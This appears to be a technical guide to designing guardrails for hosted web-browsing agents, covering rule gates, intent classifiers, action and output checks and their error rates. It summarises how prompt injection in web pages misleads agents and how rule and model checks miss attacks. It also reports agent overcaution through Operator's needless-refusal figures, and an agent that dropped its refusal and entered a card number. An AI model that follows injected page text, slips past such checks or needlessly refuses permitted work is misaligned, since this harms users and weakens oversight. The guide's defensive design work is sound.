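# Layered guardrails for web-agent services: rule gates, intent classifiers and output checks

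## What a web-agent service does and where checks can be placed

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and navigating in a browser. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it the task and the current page and turns its output into browser operations. Such agents have reached ordinary consumers. In December 2026 Google extended auto browse, the web agent in its Chrome browser, to subscribers on its cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that a Google vice president had recently used it to fill in a school-lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter.

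Older browser automation follows a script that a programmer wrote for a particular site. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent as working out each step from the user's goal and the current page. The company that runs the service therefore cannot list in advance the pages the agent will open or the buttons it will press, so it has to check the agent's work as it happens. A guardrail is a runtime check that sits outside the agent's own model and can allow, block, change or hold a request, an action or an output.

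### The four steps of a task

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 research papers on web agents and 68 open-source projects, and divides their common workflow into four stages: interpreting the goal, reading the page, planning and acting. An example from Google's developer guide *Computer use* shows how the stages fit together. A user asks for a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii on 30 June, returning on 6 July.

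The harness first has to determine the task. The user's request gives an origin, a destination and two dates, and it implies that the agent should find a flight but not buy one. In 85% of the projects that Wu and colleagues examined, a language model rewrites the request as a structured objective. The other projects pass on the user's words unchanged.

Next the harness captures the current page, such as the front page of a travel site. About two-thirds of the projects can turn a page into structured text, and about 40% can use screenshots. Some do both. Unless the harness filters the page, the model receives the advertisements, customer reviews and any hidden text along with the fares.

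In the planning step, the model compares the goal with the page and proposes what to do. Google's version returns a single operation with a short statement of its purpose, such as a click at a given point to type the destination into the search box. In the acting step, the harness converts the coordinates to the real screen size, performs the click, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. Reading, planning and acting repeat until the model returns an answer, in this case a list of flights and prices.

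### Four places for a check

A service can run its earliest check on the user's request, before the agent starts. This check can use the text of the request and perhaps account or session information, but no web content.

A check on page content runs each time the agent reads something. It mainly looks for prompt injection, which is text that someone has put in a web page or file so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Google offers developers an optional scan of every screenshot for such text. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier in Chrome that examines each page while the planning model is still working on it, and can stop actions based on a page it has flagged.

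The third place is between the plan and the browser, where an action check examines a proposed operation before the harness performs it. Google's interface can label an operation as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. In the flight task, a click on a date would go ahead, while a click on a payment button would wait for the user. Chrome adds a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives only a description of the action, not raw page content, which Parker says prevents text on a page from influencing it directly.

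The output check comes last and reviews the answer before the user receives it. The answer to the flight search contains little to check, but for a research task, the answer may be the only place where the agent combines scattered facts.

Not every service uses all four. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the guardrail that Uber runs on customer-facing agents, which checks the request and the answer but not the actions in between. They exclude attacks that arrive through documents or tools because they assume that a malicious user can reach the agent only through its public interface. That assumption is reasonable for an assistant that works mostly with the company's own systems. But a web agent reads pages written by strangers and acts on other people's sites, so the lack of checks on intermediate actions matters more. For example, if the agent sends a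 message halfway through a task, an output check can only withhold the agent's report of it, because the message has already been sent.

An action check can also miss attacks. Wu and colleagues observed that an attack from a web page usually reaches the browser as ordinary clicks and form entries, each of which looks legitimate in isolation. Google advises developers to evaluate user inputs, tool inputs and outputs, and the agent's responses, which in a browser amounts to checking at all four points. Request and answer checks run once per task, but page and action checks run in every round of the loop, so their delays and false alarms add up.

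### Guardrails and trained refusals

Language models already decline some requests because their developers trained them to. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early web agent, describes both trained refusals and separate guardrails. OpenAI trained Operator's model to refuse harmful tasks, and the model refused 97% of those in an internal test set covering harms specific to agents, such as buying illicit items. OpenAI also barred Operator from certain websites and ran a separate monitor for prompt injection. The site restrictions and the monitor are guardrails because they apply whatever the agent's own model does. Trained refusals are not guardrails, and neither is an instruction telling the agent to ask before paying, because both depend on that model behaving as intended.

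Trained refusals require no additional check, and the model can see the whole task when it declines. But the protection is uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out only about 3% of the harmful user requests in Wu and colleagues' tests but failed on 36% of the prompt-injection tasks. The protection can also weaken during a long task. Wu and colleagues describe an agent filling in a job application whose last field asked for a credit card number. The agent refused at first. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through, started again several times, came to treat the field as necessary and finally entered the number, although its instructions not to give out sensitive information had not changed.

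A service also has more freedom to adjust a guardrail than to adjust the model's refusals. After one round of adversarial testing, OpenAI raised the share of injection attempts that its monitor caught from 79% to 99% within a day. Refusals are harder to tune finely. OpenAI deliberately made Operator's model cautious about which tasks it would accept at launch. On a standard test of needless refusals, the model passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the chat model it was built from. OpenAI reported that needless refusals of agent tasks fell from 30% to 13% in a later version built on its o3 model. A company that rents its model from a laboratory has to wait for the laboratory to make such an improvement, but it can change its own guardrail the same day.

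A guardrail often works with less context than the agent, as Chrome's action check does by design, so it isn't necessarily the better judge. It also adds delay and errors of its own. A service has reason to use both protections to the extent that they fail on different cases.

### Three sources of harm

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the website or the model is at fault. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* divides risks the same way, into intentional misuse, attacks and scams on the web, and unexpected model behaviour.

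When the user has a harmful aim, the agent may work exactly as its makers intended. It finds the person, fills in the form and sends the message. The victim is usually someone outside the service who never agreed to be involved and has no way to stop the agent.

When a page is misleading, the user is innocent and often the one harmed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker with access to the agent's input from an external attacker, who cannot address the agent but can alter material it will later read. Shapira and colleagues note that an external attacker may need only the ability to post a comment, a review or an advertisement on a public site. Some misleading pages contain no instructions and rely on deceptive design, such as a box that is already ticked or a pop-up that imitates a system notice.

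Agents also make plain mistakes. OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and two cases of the agent removing labels from a batch of emails. The model dates from January 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to today's error rate, but any agent with access to a mailbox could make similar mistakes. It is not always clear whether a page misled the agent or the agent simply erred. Wu and colleagues saw agents fill in a credit card field on a course-selection form even though nothing on the page urged them to do so.

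Which remedies can work depends on the source of the harm. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm important actions reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%, and Parker presents Chrome's confirmations as protection against hostile pages as well. Confirmations don't protect against a harmful user, because the person asked to confirm is the one who wants the harm done.

### Counting errors

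A check's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, called the false-block rate when a flag blocks the user. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

OpenAI tested its prompt-injection monitor on 77 injection attempts from adversarial testing, and the monitor caught 76, a recall of about 99%. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false-positive rate of about 0.34%. OpenAI collected the attacks and the harmless screens separately, so their proportions do not indicate how often a real user meets an attack. The recall figure covers only attacks that the testers had thought of.

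The monitor checks screens one at a time, so its 0.34% false-alarm rate is per screen, and a task may involve many screens. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task of 20 screens would have a 6.5% chance of triggering at least one. The true figure would probably be lower because screens within a task resemble one another, but it would still be well above 0.34%.

### A running example

The following chapters use an invented example, a hosted browser agent for shopping, travel and research. A hosted agent's browser runs on the provider's machines, not the user's. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with agents that run as extensions in the user's browser, where they can use open sessions and sometimes local files. A hosted agent starts without that access, although a user may log in to a site during a task. Because the provider controls the harness, it can place a check at any of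 the four points.

The service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. These figures are also invented. A service with no guardrails would treat 99.9% of these requests correctly, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here. A request check with the same recall and false-positive rate as OpenAI's monitor would catch about 987 harmful requests a day, miss 13 and flag some 3,350 harmless ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead, about three-quarters of the same check's flags would be right.

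Four requests will serve as tests:

- **(a)** A user asks the agent to visit a site that is on the service's block list. The address stands in the request.
- **(b)** A user asks the agent to find a named woman's new address and to message her from fresh accounts. The request contains no forbidden word, and people look up addresses, open accounts and send messages every day for good reasons. The harm lies in the combination, which suggests that she has moved away from the user and stopped answering. Google's built-in policies restrict an agent from creating accounts or sending messages on its own, but this user would happily confirm both.
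- **(c)** A user asks a neutral research question, for example what is publicly known about the organiser of a local running club. Every page the agent reads is public and harmless. The finished answer sets out where this private person is at each hour of an ordinary day.
- **(d)** A user writes that a former partner has found her new address and keeps messaging her from fresh accounts, and asks how to report him. The request is harmless, and it shares most of its vocabulary with (b).

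Blocking (d) raises the false-positive rate by the same amount as blocking a hotel search. But the traveller can book elsewhere, while the woman in (d) loses help that she may need that day.

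## Dividing the work between the stages

A usage policy lists what people may and may not do with a provider's service. Most of its rules name a purpose or a result, such as harassment or fraud, and leave readers to judge which cases qualify. A guardrail needs a narrower rule that a single check can apply with the information available to it at that moment.

For Operator, OpenAI separated what the user wants, which it called a task, from the steps the agent takes, which it called actions. It graded both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes is an acceptable task that contains one risky action, completing the purchase, so OpenAI required a safeguard at that action. It considered trading shares too risky as a task and barred the model from helping with it.

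Severity and reversibility determine how strong a safeguard should be. The choice of check depends instead on the information needed to make the decision and when that information first becomes available during the task.

### Published rules for agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, all publish general usage policies as well as guidance for their agents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026, in force since 20 November), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all ban harassment, fraud and spam outright. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling.

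Other rules depend on facts outside the request. Anthropic forbids tracking a person's location or online activity without their consent, and looking for weaknesses in a computer system without its owner's authorisation. OpenAI forbids automating steps that materially affect someone's housing, job or credit unless a human reviews them. Anthropic has a similar requirement for recommendations on such matters, but exempts an agent that carries out a decision a person has already made. An agent that ranks rental applicants therefore needs a qualified reviewer, while one that sends out a landlord's own decision does not.

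Even a plain ban can be hard to apply. A request to place a bet is recognisable from its wording. The ban on harassment is just as firm, but the message "I hope you like your new flat" can be friendly or threatening, depending on who sends it and whether the recipient has cut off contact with them.

The agent-specific rules are closer to what a check can detect. The examples in Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* include coordinating harassment across several accounts, which fits request (b), and filing abuse reports in bulk. Request (d) is about reporting several accounts, so a check that relied on vocabulary could block a victim of harassment under a rule against abuse. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) also forbids concealing the role of AI in an interaction and automating share trades.

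Agent rules can be stricter than the general policy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't ban shopping, but their agents handle purchases differently. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before completing a purchase, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Chrome's auto browse may ask the user to take over and make the payment, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser, is not allowed to make purchases even with permission, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The companies presumably differ in how far they trust an agent to handle payments.

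Published guidance can also be inconsistent. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive data both as an action that needs confirmation and as a prohibited one. An action check can return only one answer for each action, so its developer must resolve the contradiction first.

### When the deciding information appears

Two stages work on the request alone. The rule gate applies fixed tests, such as lists, patterns and limits, without calling a model. The intent classifier is a model that classifies the request by whether the service allows its purpose.

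For request (a), the address is enough to decide, so the rule gate can refuse before the agent opens a page. The gate has to check the same list again whenever the agent follows a link, because a harmless request can lead to a blocked site. Lists also miss some sites. Anthropic blocks adult and pirated-content sites in Claude in Chrome but considers it unlikely that it has caught them all.

Whether to refuse request (b) depends on its purpose, and the user has revealed enough of that purpose for the intent classifier to refuse. If his request had been vaguer, the first evidence of it might have been an action, such as opening a third account to write to the same person.

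A purchase depends on facts that do not exist when the task begins. A user who asks the agent to book the cheapest direct flight has approved a purchase in principle, but not a particular fare or refund rule. The fare and refund rule appear at checkout, so the action check is the first stage that can compare them with what the user wanted.

A check that runs only when the agent presses "Submit" comes too late by the standard in OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*. Under that guide, typing sensitive data into a form counts as transmitting it, and so does opening a web address that contains such data.

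In request (c), the harmful timetable doesn't exist until the agent writes its answer. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent cover this case because they bar online research to "fetch or infer" personal data that people strongly expect to keep private. An output check can apply that rule, and the best suited is an exchange check, which judges the request and the answer together.

For the example service, six common harms divide as follows. The third column gives the earliest stage that can decide a clear case.

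| Harm | Deciding information | Earliest stage | Backup stage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The aim of deceiving someone, or a false claim in a message | Intent classifier | Action check before a message or form goes out | Refuse; suspend after confirmed attempts |
| Harassment | The target, the purpose and the means of contact together | Intent classifier | Action check on new accounts and messages | Refuse; send serious unclear cases to a reviewer |
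| Malware | A listed address, or the purpose and the system owner's authorisation | Rule gate for listed sites, otherwise intent classifier | Action check on downloads and uploads | Refuse; adjust the checks for verified security workers |
| Privacy invasion | A stated purpose, or the compiled answer | Intent classifier if the purpose is plain, otherwise exchange check | Exchange check for whatever the classifier passes; human review of serious cases | Refuse, or redact the answer |
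| Unauthorised purchases | The item, the price and the user's consent | Action check | Output check, which can only report the order | Ask the user to confirm, or hand over the payment |
| Dangerous instructions | The purpose, or the practical detail in the answer | Intent classifier | Output check | Refuse, or reduce to general information |

A backup is most useful when it works from different information than the first check. In the fraud row, the classifier receives only the request, while the action check receives the message the agent is about to send. If both received only the request, they would tend to miss the same cases.

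In OpenAI's July 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent, the model refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks but only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers. In a separate test of critical actions, it always asked the user before completing a financial transaction. Refusing and asking are trained behaviours, not guardrails, but they illustrate the value of a second check on financial actions, because asking could still protect a user from an unwanted transfer that the model had failed to refuse.

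### Possible responses

Refusal is suited to clear cases, and it does not have to end the whole task. For example, a service can refuse one download and still complete a price comparison. In the automatic mode of Claude in Chrome, when a safety check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user.

Redaction removes the harmful part of an answer and delivers the rest. In (c), the user could still learn how long the organiser has run the club, but not when she leaves home. Redaction doesn't help when the harmful part is all the user wanted, as with the address in (b).

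A request for confirmation belongs to cases like the purchase, where the person answering is the one who would bear the loss.

Handing a case to a person can mean returning a step to the user, as Auto browse may do for accepting terms of service, creating accounts and making payments. Returning the step would not stop the user in (b), who would create the accounts himself.

The person can instead be a reviewer who works for the service. A reviewer can weigh context that a classifier handles badly, but review takes a lot of staff time. The example service's request check, described earlier, would flag about 4,300 requests a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 360 hours, a full working day for 45 people. If the check flagged (d), the woman would have to wait in that queue. Review makes sense for the small number of cases that are both serious and unclear.

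Suspension affects everything a person does with the service, so it needs more evidence than a single flag. In the same example, suspending every flagged account would lock out more than three harmless users for each harmful one. Anthropic says that a block alone does not indicate a violation. If it suspects one, it may warn the user or limit, suspend or end their access. Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes notices after a confirmed violation, possible restrictions after repeated violations, and an appeal. For biological threats, OpenAI combines automated scanning with expert human review, bans offenders and tries to recognise them if they return under another account.

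### Requests that serve two purposes

Some requests are dual-use, meaning that the same help can serve harmful or harmless ends. For example, a security tester and a thief may ask the same question about a company's login page. Under Anthropic's policy, the difference is whether the owner has authorised the work. The owner gives that authorisation before the request and outside the conversation, and a user can claim to have it when they don't.

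A service can deal with this by verifying accounts in advance. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and eligible applicants may receive adjusted safeguards. A request check can then look up the account's status instead of inferring it from a sentence. But a student with one question about how malware works is unlikely to apply. Google allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. These exceptions could cover the student, but they are difficult to apply automatically.

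When a service cannot establish the purpose of a request, it can judge the content instead. OpenAI did this for biology in ChatGPT agent, using a three-level scale. The top level is help with weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use. The middle level is practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, which could serve vaccine research as well as an attack. The lowest level is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the top level and to withhold detailed, actionable help at the middle one. It also planned a programme to give vetted customers detailed answers at the middle level while still blocking help with weaponisation.

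Judging the level of detail is difficult too. OpenAI tested its monitor on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases between the two dual-use levels. The monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught, and about 35% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses to catch more of the dangerous ones.

A check can also decide request (c) on content. A local reporter and a stalker might both ask about the running-club organiser, and a timetable of her day would endanger her in either case, since the reporter might publish it. Anthropic's ban on compiling dossiers applies when the aim is to harass, surveil or harm someone, so a check enforcing it would have to determine the user's purpose. Anthropic separately bans tracking a person's movements without consent, including by analysing data that has already been collected. A check can apply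 that ban to the timetable without deciding what kind of person asked for it, although the policy leaves room for journalism.

### Blocking early or waiting

Blocking a request early saves the cost of running the agent and every later check on a task that will be refused. In the example service, running every harmful task to the end would add only about 0.1% to the bill, assuming harmful tasks are about as long as others. The saving matters more when someone automates abuse, for instance by sending the agent thousands of times to flood a crisis helpline.

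A stronger reason is that an early refusal leaves nothing to undo. Kim and colleagues distinguish agents that only answer, agents that also retrieve information and agents that change things, and find that the potential risk grows with each step. A single web task often progresses in the same way. Blocking (b) at the request prevents the agent from opening any accounts or sending any messages, whereas halfway through the task it may already have opened two accounts.

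An agent can cause harm just by reading a page if the user can watch its browser. Some services allow this, and OpenAI requires it on sensitive sites. The user in (b) could then read the woman's address off the screen before any output check ran.

Waiting gives a check more evidence to use. A request to find out where a former colleague now works could come from an old friend or from someone she is avoiding. The next step may make the difference clearer, since a search for her office's public contact page suggests a harmless purpose, while a search for photographs of her front door suggests a harmful one. A check that has to decide from the first sentence will often guess, and each time it wrongly refuses, a harmless user loses the whole task. Operator's needless refusals at launch showed how much harmless users can lose when a provider chooses caution.

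OpenAI's developer guide recommends that an agent do as much safe work as it can and pause immediately before the step that creates a risk. The advice is about confirmations, but the same reasoning applies to blocks. Google's auto browse instead shows the user a plan to review before the task starts. If a service gave such a plan to the intent classifier along with the request, the classifier could use the planned actions as evidence before the agent took any of them.

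How long a service can safely wait depends on when the first irreversible step happens. In a research task like (c), there may be no such step until the user receives the answer. In (b), it happens with the first message, or earlier if the address appears on a screen the user is watching.

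## Building the rule gate

The rule gate checks facts that need no interpretation: the state of the account, the length of the request, the addresses in it and its exact characters. If one of these facts is enough to justify blocking the request, the gate can block it. Otherwise, it should pass the request to the intent classifier. Later stages cannot correct a wrong block because they never receive the request.

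### The order of the checks

The gate checks account status and rate limits first because it can do so without reading the request. The web guardrail in yoker, a Python package for building agents, allows each user 60 searches a minute and 1,000 an hour by default. But it checks these limits last and counts only searches that pass every other test, so a user who tries thousands of variations on a blocked search never reaches the limit. Counting requests as they arrive avoids this problem and protects the later steps from a flood of requests.

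The next rule caps the length of requests. At Uber, 2.1% of production prompts exceed the guard model's limit, and Pal and colleagues reject them before they use a graphics processor. The same share of the example service's traffic would be 21,000 requests a day, at least 20,000 of them harmless. The gate should therefore return a message requesting a shorter version and not count the long request as suspected abuse. Checking only the first part of a long request would be worse than rejecting it, because the agent would still act on the rest.

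The gate then normalises the text, converting it to a standard form that patterns can match. It replaces look-alike letters, removes invisible characters and decodes encoded passages. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for a model that reads security logs. It caught all 50 attacks disguised in one of four ways and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary log lines. They had designed the gate to undo those four disguises, so the result mainly confirms that it works as intended. Requests from the public are also more varied than server logs.

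Normalisation can damage innocent text. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones garbles a request in Russian, and ordinary Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters that yoker strips. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a safer method for a guardrail on agents that run commands on computers. The guardrail keeps the original text, adds each decoded version, checks them all and applies the most severe verdict, so an extra decoding step can reveal a match but never hide one. The agent should still receive the user's original words.

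Once the text is in a standard form, the gate extracts any web addresses and compares them with the service's block list. In yoker, an entry for `example.com` matches only that exact name, so the operator has to write `*.example.com` to cover `www.example.com` as well.

The gate also blocks private network addresses, which lead to machines inside an organisation rather than on the public internet. A user who sends a hosted agent to such an address might reach the provider's internal systems, an attack known as server-side request forgery. A common target is the cloud metadata service, from which a rented server can fetch its own credentials. Because an ordinary-looking hostname can point to a private address, yoker looks up where each one leads. This step fails open, meaning that if the lookup fails, yoker logs the failure and lets the hostname through. A hostname may also point to a different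 address by the time the browser opens it. The provider should therefore block private addresses in the browser's network settings too.

Patterns for known harmful items come last, such as the exact text of a scam message that reviewers have confirmed, or a password that someone is about to paste into a public search. For passwords, yoker looks for the word "password" followed by an equals sign and a value, so it allows a search for a tutorial on storing passwords.

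The pseudocode below combines these steps and returns one of three verdicts: block, pass on, or pass on with a flag. The flag identifies the matching rule for the intent classifier.

```
function rule_gate(request, account):
    count_request(account)
    if suspended(account) or over_limit(account):
        return BLOCK
    if length(request) > MAX_LENGTH:
        return BLOCK                  # ask for a shorter request

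    versions = [request] + normalised_versions(request)

    for address in addresses_in(versions):
        if is_private(address) or on_block_list(address):
            return BLOCK

    flags = []
    for rule in patterns:
        if rule matches any of versions:
            if rule.may_block:
                return BLOCK
            add rule.name to flags

    if flags is not empty:
        return PASS_WITH_FLAG(flags)
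    return PASS                       # undecided, not "safe"
```

The service should set `may_block` only for patterns that almost never match harmless text. All other patterns can add a flag at most.

Request (a) passes the account and length checks, but the block list stops it. The service can tell the user that it does not open that site without running a model. If the user had described the site without giving its address, the gate would have passed the request on, and the same list would have stopped the agent when it tried to open the page.

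### When no rule matches

A rule match is evidence of whatever the rule was written to find. The pseudocode has no "safe" verdict because the lack of a match shows only that the request contains nothing on the gate's lists.

Koutidis and colleagues also let their gate block a log line but never clear one. Their test set held another 150 attacks that used none of the four disguises, and the gate caught none of them. If the gate had cleared every line that matched no rule, three-quarters of the 200 attacks would have gone through unchecked.

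AgentTrust allows an action by default when no rule matches, although an operator can choose human review instead. That default is understandable in a tool for developers, whose agents spend much of their time listing files and running tests, because sending every unmatched action to a person would be unworkable. A service with an intent classifier doesn't have to choose between these options, because it can send unmatched requests to the classifier.

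Some designs deliberately use rules to approve actions. *HASTE* (2026) gives an example gate that blocks prohibited actions, allows read-only and routine ones, and sends the rest to a model. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes an agent proxy that skips its model check for reading and web searches to avoid false alarms. These gates base each approval on a known type of action, but read-only actions on the web can still be harmful. Request (b) begins with a search for a woman's new address, which the proxy would let through without its model check.

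### How long the checks take

In *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) timed a pattern check over 10,000 runs. It took 241 microseconds on average, compared with 12 for a run with no check, and 99% of runs finished within about 400. The check looks for private data such as passwords and bank details, not for harmful requests, and a stand-in replaced the language model during the test. But matching patterns against text takes much the same work in both cases, so the figure is a reasonable guide. At that speed, checking the example service's million daily requests would take about four minutes of computing time.

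*Beyond Static Sandboxing*, *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) and *Parallax* (2026) each report how long a rule check and a model check take in the same agent guardrail.

| Source | Rule check | Model check |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Static Sandboxing* | 0.1 ms | about 800 ms |
| *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* | under 0.02 ms | about 200 to 2,200 ms |
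| *Parallax* | under 1 ms | about 2,100 ms (median) |

The very short time in the second row covers checks of signatures and data formats, which are simpler than a search through text.

Specialised guard models are much faster than the models in the table. Pal and colleagues report a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call at Uber. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 57 milliseconds for a guard model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 792 milliseconds for an earlier model that writes out its reasoning first. Even Uber's calls take about 80 to 100 times as long as the pattern check that Sidik and colleagues timed.

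A guardrail classed as rule-based can still be slow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guardrails for robots, found that a purely rule-based one added practically no time to a task. Two others in the same class added 7.6 and 22.8 seconds because they use a language model to interpret or apply the rules. In a web gate, the step most likely to cause a delay is looking up a domain name's IP address, which may require waiting for another machine. The comments in yoker's code warn about this delay and recommend storing recent results.

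### Testing a stronger set of rules

In a second *AgentTrust* paper, published a month after the first, Yang (2026) tested how much writing more rules helps to catch attacks that the original rules missed. Yang started with the original system's 170 rules, which already covered cloud services, databases and stored credentials. Each action could receive one of four verdicts (allow, warn, review or block), and a verdict counted as accurate only if it exactly matched the correct one.

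On 630 test actions from the first paper, the rules scored 95.4%, but Yang had already added rules for some actions that the system had missed. For a harder test, Yang assembled 189 new actions without consulting the rules, and mixed dangerous actions with harmless ones that look similar. A second person, who was not an author, labelled them without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). On this set, the 170 rules scored 48.1%. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones.

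To give rules their best chance, Yang then wrote more by hand for cloud, deployment and server-management systems, using separate development examples that covered the same families of threats. The additions raised accuracy on the 189 held-out actions to 56.1%. The table gives accuracy by category for the rules and for Claude Opus 4.8 acting as a judge. Yang calls a threat lexical if a fixed piece of text reveals it, and semantic if it depends on what the action means in context.

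| Category | Yang's label | 170 rules | With added rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting changes through system commands | Lexical | 73% | 77% | 82% |
| Files and configuration | Mixed | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Cloud accounts and secrets | Mixed | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Data sent over the network | Semantic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build and deployment systems | Semantic | 36% | 48% | 96% |
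| Software packages | Semantic | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Monitoring, including hard harmless cases | Semantic | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | Semantic | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All | | 48% | 56% | 85% |

The added rules did nothing for three of the five categories that Yang labels as semantic (software packages, monitoring and databases), but the other two improved by 13 and 12 points. Yang's conclusion that the rules did nothing for the semantic categories is therefore too broad. Elsewhere, Yang counts those two among the categories with stable signatures. Each probably contains both semantic threats and threats with stable signatures. For example, some stolen data goes to a recognisable address, so a list can catch it.

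The study's categories are also small, averaging about 24 actions, so a rise of four points is a single action. The person who wrote the extra rules was also arguing that rules have a limit, and another author might have written better ones. Yang cites a "cheat" rule set that scored only 47.6% as evidence that even heavy tuning fails. By the paper's description, that set involved just four rules for made-up domain names, so it is weak evidence of what heavy tuning could achieve.

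The added rules were still worth having because they cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 52.9% to 33.3% without raising the share of harmless actions flagged. The test used only commands, database queries and similar actions, so its percentages don't carry over to web requests, but the argument about look-alike cases still applies to them.

### Requests that look alike

A rule that matches patterns in a request's text cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with the same text. It either blocks both, which adds a false positive, or allows both, which misses the harmful one.

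Yang's clearest example is a command that displays a password stored on a group of servers. An engineer repairing a program and a thief might type the same command. A list of approved destinations can fail similarly, because a thief may send stolen data to a storage service that the company uses.

A model given only the text can't tell look-alikes with identical wording apart any better than a rule can. It needs more information, such as who owns the account or what the agent did earlier. But most look-alikes differ in wording, and a model has an advantage over a rule there because it can take account of how the words relate to one another.

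Requests (b) and (d) show the difference. Suppose the service writes a pattern for requests that mention messages, a new address and new accounts. It matches both (b), where the user wants to send the messages, and (d), where the user is receiving them. An exception for the word "report" would let (d) through, but the pattern would still catch a woman who asks how to get a court order, and it would miss a harasser who mentions a report.

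If this pattern can block requests, the gate blocks both the harasser and his victim. If it can only flag them, both requests go to the intent classifier with the same flag. Without the pattern, both pass through the gate unflagged. The flag is useful only if it leads the classifier to examine the request more closely without settling the result. Classifiers can also give too much weight to sensitive words.

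Comparing a request with past cases has the same problem. For 98 actions in semantic categories, Yang tried reusing the verdict on the most similar earlier action. Accuracy was about 58%, roughly the same as always choosing the most common verdict. The harmful and harmless versions were so similar that the search often returned the wrong one.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Blocklists go out of date because harmful sites move to new addresses and blocked addresses may pass to innocent owners. Each entry should include its source, the reason for the block, the date someone last checked it and the date of its next review. There also needs to be a way for people to complain, since the owner of a wrongly blocked shop may be the first to notice the mistake.

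The drop in Yang's results from 95.4% to 48.1% shows why maintainers need to test the gate on some cases that no rule author has seen. If they add a rule for every case the gate misses and then test on those same cases, the score will rise even when the gate does no better on new ones.

Yang also proposes a way to add rules automatically. When the model judge finds a threat with a fixed signature, the system turns the signature into a rule, so the next identical case needs no model call. In a simulation of 45,000 actions, which replayed stored verdicts instead of using live traffic, the share sent to the judge fell from 50% to 44%. A service that tried this should have a person approve each new rule, because a mistake by the judge would otherwise become a permanent block.

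Over-broad patterns are easy to write by accident. One of yoker's patterns matches the word "bearer" followed by another word, because programs often send access keys in that form. It would also block a search for "bearer bonds". Another check converts long numbers into network addresses, to catch private addresses written that way. If someone types a Los Angeles phone number with the area code 213 as ten digits without spaces, it converts to a private address, so yoker would refuse to search for it.

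Even a word strongly associated with harm is a poor reason to block a request. Suppose a word appears in half of the example service's harmful requests and in only 1% of the harmless ones. A rule that blocked it would stop 500 harmful requests a day and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one. Before a new pattern can block anything, the service should run it for a while as a flag and have someone read a sample of the matches.

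Account checks and address lists work equally well in any language, but an English word list doesn't cover requests in Spanish. Translating the list only partly solves the problem. A Finnish or Turkish word takes many forms, and Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a pattern that relies on word boundaries may fail. The same length cap also allows far more content in some languages than in others, since 500 characters of Chinese hold far more than 500 characters of English. If operators don't monitor matches by language, they may mistake a low number of flags in one language for good behaviour when the rules don't cover that language.

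### Rules applied after a model

A service can also use fixed rules to override a model's verdict. Temporal, a workflow software company, describes this method in its guide *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026). A model first labels a message as safe, for review, or to be blocked. Fixed rules then search the message for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses. A match changes the verdict to "block", and no rule can make a verdict more lenient. The system records the model's original reasoning so that a reviewer can see what the rule overrode.

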